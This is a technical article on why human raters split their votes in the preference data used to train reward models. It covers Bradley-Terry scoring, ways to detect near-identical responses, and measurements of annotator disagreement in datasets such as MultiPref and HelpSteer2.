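# Split votes in human preference data: prompts with several valid answers and responses that raters cannot tell apart

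## How human comparisons become a reward model

Preference data record which of two responses a person liked better. A company training a language model shows a rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler") a prompt and two responses, and the rater picks one. Many thousands of these choices go into training. Raters often split on the choice. This can happen because the prompt has several good answers and people want different ones, or because the two responses are so alike that there is little to choose between them, and a stored vote looks the same in either case.

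Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these records valuable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. They then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The last step required no further labeling. The language model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model toward responses with higher scores.

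The effect was large enough that raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times bigger. But the rankings affect the finished model only through the reward model's scores, so anything about the raters that the scores don't capture is lost. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that these preferences were mostly those of their own labelers and researchers.

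RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Human preferences are now used largely for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, which people are also likely to disagree about. Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without first training a separate reward model. DPO treats the rise in a response's log-probability, relative to the starting model, as the response's reward.

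### One comparison, from prompt to label

In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert presents two responses to a prompt asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other from GPT-4o, both in February 2025. Poem A rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B rhymes loosely and has a joke about three seconds of memory. A rater reads both and says which they prefer, though neither is wrong.

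The interface determines which answers raters can give. A forced choice offers only "A" or "B". Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, also lets them declare a tie. Other projects ask how much better the preferred response is. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early Claude models, which has no midpoint.

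Most of that detail is discarded before training. Developers usually reduce even a rater's graded answer to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that, conventionally, a single rater judges each pair. The goldfish comparison is reduced to the prompt, the two poems and one bit recording which poem was chosen. Outsiders can seldom see the original data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

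### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn such bits into scores, nearly everyone uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% probability of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Changing the sign of the gap swaps the probabilities for A and B, so a gap of −1 gives A 27%.

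The model's predictions depend only on the gap between two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing without the other response's score. Gaps also add up. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C, and the model has to predict that 88% of raters will choose A over C. Real votes may not follow this pattern. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit their votes.

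The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. For each stored comparison, training computes the loss

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and adjusts the network to make the average loss smaller. The loss is small when the network gave the chosen response a much higher score, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the network confidently favored the response that the rater rejected.

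| Reward gap, A minus B | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.31 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values really are a single number. The formula is best treated as a convenient approximation, and the useful question is how it handles split votes.

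### What one vote records, and what many votes record

Let p be the preference share, the fraction of some population that prefers response A to response B. Padmakumar and colleagues treat p as the quantity a reward model should predict. Suppose p is 0.51 for the goldfish poems and 0.99 for a comparison between a correct answer and an obvious blunder. If a single rater judges each pair and picks A both times, both records contain only a chosen response and a rejected one, so the near-even split on the poems is lost.

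With many votes on the same comparison the difference comes back. Write d for the reward gap. If a share p of the votes goes to A, the average loss is

−p ln sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) ln sigmoid(−d).

The slope of this expression in d is sigmoid(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where sigmoid(d) = p, and solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The gap that minimizes the average loss is 0.04 for a 51:49 split and 4.6 for a 99:1 split. If a reward model gave the goldfish poems a gap of 4.6, its average loss would be 2.26, compared with 0.69 at the best gap, because almost half the votes would contradict a confident prediction. With a single vote for A, there are no opposing votes to limit the gap. The slope of the loss is sigmoid(d) − 1, where d is the gap. This is negative everywhere, so the loss on that one record keeps falling as the gap widens.

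Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that training on single votes does harm by pushing scores apart on contested comparisons, since the loss falls as the difference grows in favor of whichever response one rater picked. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the distribution that the data come from, equals a constant plus a weighted measure of the distance between the true preference shares and the predicted ones. Minimizing this loss therefore recovers the true shares if some set of scores can reproduce them all, and otherwise gives the closest fit that the model allows. Since the loss function has the right target, any failure has to come from the limits of the formula, too little data or how the network generalizes.

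Generalization can also help, because averaging across similar comparisons can replace repeated votes on the same one. For example, raters might judge 1,000 different pairs of poems, one rhymed and one in free verse, once each, and choose the rhymed poem 510 times. A network that distinguished these poems only by rhyme would settle at a gap of about 0.04, although no pair received a second vote. This averaging fails where the network cannot recognize which comparisons are alike, or where it sees the same record so often that it memorizes the vote. Partly to avoid memorization, the usual practice, according to Lambert, is a single pass through the data, although *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than one pass can help.

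However a reward model is trained, a developer with one vote per comparison cannot check the model's predicted vote share for any particular comparison, because a single vote doesn't show how raters would split. A small panel gives only a rough estimate. Three raters judging an evenly split comparison will agree unanimously one time in four by chance, and it takes roughly 10,000 votes to distinguish a 51:49 split from an even one with 95% confidence.

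*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets the Bradley-Terry probability p in the usual way, as the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population picks A. It assumes that each rater's answer is fixed, so chance enters only through which rater is asked. But the formula fits equally well if every rater is undecided and might answer differently on another day. If half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, p is 0.5 and the best-fitting reward gap is zero, and the same is true if every rater chooses by coin toss.

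If split votes come from raters who really do prefer different answers, then giving each response a single score also settles their disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that once raters differ, the Bradley-Terry model becomes an assumption about social choice, meaning how to combine different people's preferences. DPO makes the same assumption, because it drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula.

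### Measures of agreement and error

Research on split votes often uses four measures. The first involves only the raters, and the other three compare a reward model's predictions with people's choices.

**Cohen's kappa** measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two raters who each choose A half the time will agree on half the comparisons by chance, so if they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5.

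**Pearson correlation** measures how closely predicted and observed shares follow a straight line across a set of comparisons. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. It does not depend on scale, so predictions between 45% and 55% can correlate perfectly with observed shares that run from 5% to 95%.

**Mean absolute error**, which Padmakumar and colleagues report as L1 loss, is the average distance between the predicted and observed shares. It can reveal the squeezed predictions just described, but a model that predicts 50% for everything will still score well when the true shares are near 50%.

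**Calibration** is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all comparisons where a calibrated reward model predicts a 70% chance that a rater prefers A, about 70% of the votes go to A.

### Two sources of split votes

In December 2024, Vishakh Padmakumar, Chuanyang Jin, Hannah Rose Kirk and He He named the two sources of split votes the "Plurality of Responses to Prompts" and the "Indistinguishability of Responses".

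A question about what to cook tonight has several valid answers. If one response proposes roast chicken and the other a lentil curry, both are good answers, but a vegetarian and a keen meat-eater will consistently vote for different ones. Other prompts with several valid answers divide people less firmly. Malik and colleagues use the instruction "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers, and probably few people care which one they get.

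In the second case, raters cannot tell the responses apart. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the two responses are "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital." In a forced choice, the rater must still pick one. Lambert reproduces a real example, a ChatGPT screen on which he was asked to choose between two responses with very similar content.

The dinner question and the Canberra question can both produce a preference share near 0.5, and a well-fitted reward model will then give each a gap near zero. But half the people who asked about dinner would be disappointed to get the other answer, while nobody who asked about Canberra would mind. Padmakumar and colleagues claim in their abstract that reward models match people's preferences poorly in both situations. Their measurements support this claim for prompts with several valid answers, but hardly support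 it for near-identical responses.

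## Sorting comparisons by prompt and by response pair

Comparisons can be sorted by whether the prompt has one correct answer or several and whether a rater can tell the two responses apart. Padmakumar and colleagues put both questions to three people for each comparison in a test set and used the majority answer to each. The raters decided whether the prompt had a single factually correct response or "multiple possible correct answers", and whether the two responses were clearly different or had "essentially the same content, just with minor stylistic variations". The answers give four categories, which Padmakumar and colleagues illustrate with the capital of France and the best season of the year.

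| | Raters can tell the responses apart | The responses say the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "Paris" or "London" | "Paris is the capital" or "The capital is Paris" |
| Several valid answers | "Fall" or "summer" | "Fall" or "autumn" |

Nearly all raters should choose Paris over London. The two sentences that name Paris are like the two about Canberra, and the choice between fall and summer is a matter of taste, like the choice of dinner. Raters should also have little reason to choose between "fall" and "autumn", though a British rater might well prefer "autumn" and an American "fall".

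A developer can answer both questions before collecting any votes, which is useful when only one rater judges each pair. The sorting can't explain a particular split, but it narrows the likely explanations.

### Hard cases

Some prompts have several valid answers only because the user left something out. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state, and a clarifying question would settle which. A clarifying question won't settle which season is best, because people who understand that question still give different answers. The raters' instructions would put both prompts in the same category, but the prompts call for different remedies. A developer can add the missing context to the Georgia prompt and expect the split to disappear.

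Many real prompts are both underspecified and open-ended. For example, one user in the chat logs that Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted for *Artificial Hivemind* asked about "a good secondhand market laptop for learning Python". The user gave no budget, and even two people with the same budget could want different laptops.

Equal quality is also easy to confuse with equal content. Roast chicken and lentil curry could get the same average rating, but they are different answers. Even an explicit tie doesn't show that two responses are alike. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, distinguish ties, which they treat as shared indifference, from disagreement, but they also point out that some options are roughly equivalent while others are incomparable. A rater who can't rank a sonnet against a limerick may choose "tie" even though the two poems are clearly different.

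The instructions are weakest on responses that have the same content in a different form. A numbered list and three paragraphs containing the same facts differ by more than "minor stylistic variations", but they are not clearly different answers. Raters can care a good deal about form. Xu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from MultiPref, a public preference dataset, in which the user wants recipes for five blue cocktails. One response starts with the ingredients of a Blue Hawaiian, and the other starts with a cheerful remark about how fun blue cocktails are. The two annotators chose differently, which Xu and colleagues classify as a difference in stylistic preference.

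Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured how much form affects whether two responses seem alike. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses, first for overall similarity and then separately for meaning and form, with three ratings per pair. Meaning had the stronger rank correlation with overall similarity, at 0.71 after controlling for form, but form still had a correlation of 0.33 after controlling for meaning. Judgments of form were most closely associated with obvious features such as lists, length and headers. The researchers had edited some of the pairs to vary the form while keeping the content, so the exact figures depend on that choice. Still, a pair should count as near-identical only if the form is close too, because otherwise a developer will mistake a preference for shorter responses for no preference at all.

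Two responses can also look nearly identical but differ in an important way. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is unsafe in pregnancy" differ by one word, and one of them could cause serious harm. A hurried rater may miss the difference, and a careful rater who knows nothing about the drug will see it but not know which response is right. Either rater might guess, even though the comparison has a correct answer.

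### Detecting near-identical responses

People can sort a small test set by hand, but a whole training set needs an automatic measure of whether two responses mean the same thing. The simplest measure counts shared words, but it fails, as the season examples show. Replacing "fall" with "summer" in "The best season is fall" leaves four of the five words unchanged, and so does replacing it with "autumn". Both pairs get the same score, although only "fall" and "summer" are different answers.

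Embedding similarity is meant to handle synonyms. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with related meanings toward vectors that point in similar directions. If a and b are the vectors of two responses, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. A developer could choose a threshold, such as 0.8, and treat every pair above it as near-identical.

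Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if they disagree. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. When a language model decided which responses had different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 and 20% of pairs scored above 0.8. When a clustering algorithm decided, the median was 0.72 and 32% scored above 0.8. Responses to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look like a much stricter threshold than it is.

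Embedding scores also capture very little of a response's form. In Qiu and colleagues' data, their rank correlation was 0.08 with similarity in length and −0.02 with similarity in the use of headers. One pair scored 0.852, yet people rated it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, in both directions, correlated better with human judgments of meaning than one score for the whole response did (0.61 against 0.42). Two standard measures of word overlap reached about 0.53. With only 90 pairs, the ranking of these methods is uncertain. None of the correlations is high enough to sort individual pairs reliably, and a threshold chosen for one embedding model may not suit another.

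Entailment is a stricter test. Response A entails response B if anyone who accepts A must also accept B. A developer can check this with a classifier that labels a pair of texts "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", running it in both orders and counting the responses as equivalent only if each entails the other. A good classifier will label "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is London" a contradiction, however similar the sentences look. It will also detect added information, since "The capital is Paris, on the Seine" entails "The capital is Paris" but not the other way round.

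That strictness causes its own errors. Two long responses almost always differ in some small detail, so entailment fails in one direction and the pair counts as different even if no rater would care. Poems and mottos often make no claims, so it is unclear what they could entail. People also don't always agree on what follows from what. Xu and colleagues cite an example in which 100 annotators judged whether the statement that technological advances generally come in waves entails that advances in electronics do. Entailment was chosen by 82, neutral by 17 and contradiction by one. Entailment also ignores form, so a table and a paragraph with the same facts would count as equivalent.

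Another option is to have a language model name the main idea of each response, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These labels don't rely on embeddings, but they are coarse. Two river metaphors get the same label even if one is far better written. In addition, 132 of the 750 responses to a prompt asking for a metaphor about time offered several metaphors instead of one.

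Combining the methods seems safest for preference data. A developer could call a pair near-identical only if the responses are similar in length and formatting and their content matches according to an entailment test or a language model. Embedding similarity takes little compute, so the developer could use it to pick candidates for this check, then have people review a sample of the results.

### Sorting prompts with a language model

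Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort prompts for Infinity-Chat, a dataset of real user queries. They started with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, and kept the 37,426 non-toxic English queries of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o then labeled each query by whether it sought meaningful information, whether it was a greeting or a question about the model itself, and whether it had a single best response or several equally valid ones. The instructions gave the square root of 64 as an example of a request with a single answer and ideas for improving communication at work as an example of one with many.

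The filter left 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones, so about three quarters of the remaining queries had several valid answers. GPT-4o also rewrote unclear queries, which may have removed some ambiguities that a rater of the original prompt would have faced.

Jiang and colleagues had 86 people check 100 of the open-ended queries, with three people per query. The majority agreed that the query was open-ended in 89% of cases. Because the check covered only queries that GPT-4o had called open-ended, it doesn't measure how many open-ended queries GPT-4o wrongly called closed. The participants agreed less about how open a query was. For one query, one person thought there were fewer than three reasonable answers, while the other two thought there were more than 20.

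A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a different answer. Jiang and colleagues list a request for a thank-you email to someone called Kathy as closed, because the user specifies what the email should say. They list a request to paraphrase a sentence as open-ended. Padmakumar and colleagues asked their raters about a single *factually correct* response. Under that wording, the email request would probably count as having several valid answers, since many different emails would do. Their raters put 106 of 150 comparisons in that category, which is close to Infinity-Chat's three quarters, but the two figures come from different questions about different kinds of data. A developer who reports such a share should also publish the exact question.

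### Open-ended prompts with near-identical responses

Even when a prompt has many valid answers, the two responses a rater compares may be versions of the same answer. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended queries from Infinity-Chat and sampled 50 responses to each from every model they tested, with settings that allow considerable randomness. For each model and query, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of responses, and this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical answers.

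Responses were only slightly more varied for prompts that allowed more valid answers. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.80 for prompts that at least one participant thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

The 79% figure doesn't mean that 79% of pairs are near-identical, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas often score above 0.8. But the measure doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61% of response pairs still scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate that Schaeffer and colleagues found among pairs with different ideas.

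Newer models show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. Of the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor for time, 85% compared it to a river, so a developer who drew two of them at random would have about a 72% chance of getting two river metaphors. Time was one of the least varied topics, however. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labeling model could classify.

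Schaeffer and colleagues have no human baseline to show whether people would be more varied, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers in their small crowdsourced pilot. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks resemble each other more than people's answers do. Whether people are more varied hardly matters for sorting comparisons, because the rater is choosing between two model responses and only their similarity counts.

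It matters more whether the two responses come from the same model. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models, most of them open-weight and released between 2024 and 2026, on 279 open-ended prompts. Average embedding similarity was 0.90 within a model and 0.82 between models. (They used a different embedding model from Jiang and colleagues, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.) The difference in form was much larger. Two responses from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and two from different models by 1,511. A pair from two models will often have similar content in a noticeably different form, and raters may have real preferences about the form.

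Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The researchers didn't test the largest proprietary models, but a developer who samples both responses from one recent model should probably expect more near-identical pairs than a few years ago.

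Developers can address this when they collect the responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings of their prompts, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) suggests that a broad prompt may bring out a familiar default at first, and more distinctive answers only under sustained probing. If so, a dataset with two responses per prompt will contain many defaults.

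A developer who sorts by prompt alone will put all these pairs in the same category as a choice between fall and summer. An even vote on two river metaphors will then look like evidence that people want different metaphors for time, even though both responses used the same one. It is better to compare the responses first, and to attribute a split to the prompt's several valid answers only if the responses offer different ones.

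### What the two questions leave out

Raters also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the prompt or the responses. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, divides the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors include ambiguous language, missing context and poor-quality text. Task factors include the guidelines, the rating scale, the interface and the order in which items appear. Annotator factors include lasting personal preferences, group background, inconsistency and carelessness. Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation.

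Both sorting questions are about the data, but a split vote usually also depends on the raters or the task. Raters split between fall and summer because their tastes differ and the prompt leaves room for those tastes. They split between two sentences naming Paris mainly because the task forces a choice, and many would presumably declare a tie if they could. Xu and Jurgens stress that these factors interact, and note that the same text can be ambiguous under one formulation of the task and clear under another.

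The two questions don't cover most of the reasons raters could split on Paris against London. Raters misread guidelines, get tired and sometimes rush to earn more. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the rate is close to that for preference comparisons, inconsistency alone would produce many split votes in all four categories. Asking annotators to explain their choices helps separate mistakes from real differences, but according to Xu and colleagues it doesn't fully solve the problem.

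The questions also don't account for who the raters are. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, race, age and politics can affect judgments of toxic language, while demographics explain little in tasks such as rating word similarity. So the same comparison may split one panel and not another. A panel of keen meat-eaters might vote unanimously for the roast chicken, even though the question of what to cook tonight has several valid answers.

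## How much raters disagree, and about what

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to show one comparison to two people and check whether they choose the same response. If a share p of the population prefers response A, two raters picked at random will both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)². They therefore agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The probability that two raters agree is 82% when p is 0.9, 58% when p is 0.7 and 50% when p is 0.5. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) derives an equivalent formula by coding a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If μ is the average vote, two raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Both formulas depend only on how the population splits, so raters will agree half the time on any evenly split comparison, whether it's the dinner question or the two sentences about Canberra.

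Average agreement across a dataset is even harder to interpret. Raters agree 68% of the time if every comparison splits 80:20, but also if 36% of the comparisons are unanimous and the other 64% split evenly. The share of comparisons with any disagreement also depends on panel size. On a comparison that splits 70:30, two raters disagree 42% of the time, but a panel of three has at least one dissenter 63% of the time and a panel of four 75%. A dataset with more raters per comparison will therefore appear more contested even if its comparisons are no more divisive.

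### Two datasets with several raters per comparison

Few public datasets include several people's individual votes on the same comparison. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how different groups of raters label the same items, had to drop PRISM, a large preference dataset, because no two participants rated the same conversation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this shortage by obtaining and releasing the individual annotations behind two existing datasets, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the comparisons with the most disagreement.

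MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, with four raters for each. The raters chose a response or declared a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, with three to five raters for each. Its raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

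Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. A stricter definition requires that each response have at least one rater who significantly preferred it, and 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2 meet it. So in most of MultiPref's diverging comparisons, at least one side had only slight preferences.

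Agreement between raters was low in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so "slightly better" against "much better" counts far less than opposite choices. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. If raters were choosing between two equally popular options, those values would mean they agreed about 63% and 69% of the time, but this conversion is only a rough guide for a graded scale.

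Some of MultiPref's disagreement may come from mixing two kinds of raters. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison. *Whose Gold?* found that the two groups disagreed substantially about individual comparisons but ranked the six language models in the dataset identically. A developer could therefore use either group to find out which model is better, but would get noticeably different labels from each when training a reward model on the individual comparisons.

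Four votes also give only a coarse estimate of the preference share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses vote shares from MultiPref that take only the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the population splits 70:30 on a comparison, four raters will split evenly about 26% of the time.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 diverging comparisons each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and listed ten causes of disagreement, which they grouped into underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors. To test the list, three of the researchers labeled another 50 comparisons from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, so they often differed about why raters had split.

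The table gives the frequency of each cause and how it relates to the two sorting questions about the prompt and the responses.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Relation to the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Several valid answers, different responses |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Several valid answers, different responses |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Any prompt; content may be the same |
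| Format | 20% | 32% | Any prompt; content may be the same |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Any prompt; best level depends on the user |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | Fits neither: raters dispute what the model should do |
| Refusal over capabilities | 4% | 4% | Fits neither: raters dispute what the model should attempt |
| One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Fits neither: raters dispute whether to answer |
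| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% | Same decision, different explanation or tone |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Fits neither: raters miss an error or weigh it differently |

The percentages add up to more than 160% in each dataset because disagreement over a single comparison can have several causes. They are also rough estimates, since even with all 100 comparisons, a frequency of 20% could easily be off by eight percentage points.

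Only underspecification and aesthetic taste fit the case where a prompt has several valid answers and people disagree about which one they want. One HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both responses to a request for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" were nonsense poems, and raters disagreed about which was better.

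Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and it can divide raters on any kind of prompt. For example, a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Either answer would be valid, but the responses didn't argue for different metals. One listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depended on personal preference, so the raters probably disagreed about length.

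Split votes over refusals are harder to classify. When one response helps design a video game about overthrowing the US government and the other declines, raters can easily tell them apart, but they disagree about whether the prompt has one correct answer. Comparisons between two refusals come closest to near-identical responses, since neither gives the user the requested answer, but raters may care whether a refusal lectures them. These comparisons made up 20% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a set that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness.

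Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error, and the low frequency of errors supports this. The evidence that any particular feature caused a split is weaker. They inferred causes from the comparisons, and responses from different models often differ in length. To show that length divides raters, they would also need to know how often it differs when raters agree. A difference in length also doesn't show that a rater who chose the shorter response would choose it again.

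### Twenty-five ratings per comparison

Larger panels show more accurately how opinion is distributed. For Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts, formed ten pairs of responses to each and collected 25 judgments per pair, or 12,500 in total. They also had 25 people rate each of 15 responses per prompt on a scale from 1 to 5, which produced 18,750 ratings. With 25 votes, the margin of error around an even split is still about 20 percentage points, but this is small enough to distinguish 50:50 from 80:20.

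Jiang and colleagues measured the disagreement in each set of judgments by its Shannon entropy. An answer given by a share q of the raters contributes −q log₂ q, and the entropy is the sum over all possible answers. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.47 for a 90:10 split, and 1 if two answers each get half the votes. The entropies of the pairwise judgments were mostly high, and on some pairs every available answer got a similar share of the votes. The ratings of single responses followed a similar pattern.

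This shows that people often disagree about responses to open-ended prompts, but it doesn't show that open-endedness causes the disagreement, because Jiang and colleagues didn't collect the same ratings for prompts with one correct answer. Entropy also doesn't distinguish disagreement about which response is better from disagreement about how much better it is. Raters could choose a strong or a weak preference, so if all 25 preferred response A and about half of them preferred it strongly, the entropy would be close to 1 even though nobody preferred B.

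Jiang and colleagues also used a second measure of disagreement, which depends only on the direction of each vote. They added half the number of ties to the number of votes for the more popular response, divided by the number of raters and subtracted the result from 1. An even split scores about 0.5, the maximum, but so does a pair that all 25 raters call a tie. The pairs ranked as most contested could therefore include some that raters agreed were equally good, such as near-identical responses.

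### Preferring one answer and accepting both

A vote for one response doesn't show what the rater thinks of the other. To find out, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, gave participants three model responses to each prompt and let them mark any number as acceptable. The 107 prompts covered topics that Malaysians discuss online, including religion, language and work. Twenty Malaysians took part, with three judging each prompt, which produced 321 sets of answers.

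Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of the 321 cases (70%), including 85 in which they accepted all three. They accepted exactly one in 90 cases. In one example from the study, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A person may find both answers acceptable but have to reject one in a forced choice.

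Chua and colleagues instead emphasize that on 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority of the participants who judged them. They call this "hidden consensus" because a method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others. But participants accepted 65% of the responses they rated (625 of 963). If every judgment had been an independent random choice with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The 79% figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses and is poor evidence that they agreed on which ones to accept.

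Chua and colleagues checked whether participants who accepted more responses were less discerning. They found no correlation between how many responses a person accepted and how often those choices matched the majority (r = −0.09), but the test was weak because it had only 20 participants.

The study didn't record which response each person liked best, so it can't measure how often people prefer different answers while accepting both. It does show that a forced choice can discard information that matters for the final model. Suppose a vegetarian will accept only lentil curry, while a meat-eater prefers chicken but would happily eat either. Their votes split evenly, but the curry is clearly the better answer to give both of them because both would accept it.

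### Disagreement that comes from the task

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines as noise that better procedures can usually reduce. One way to look for such noise is to change the task but keep the same responses.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each comparison in two formats. In one, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or "none", and said how much better it was. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the separate ratings and 0.43 for the preferences.

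However, the students mostly disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (all the same items), compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the particular comparison.

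That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, a student's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% agreement between two different students in the preference format. But the students never repeated a task in the same format, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who judged the same comparisons again three days later chose the same side 68% of the time.

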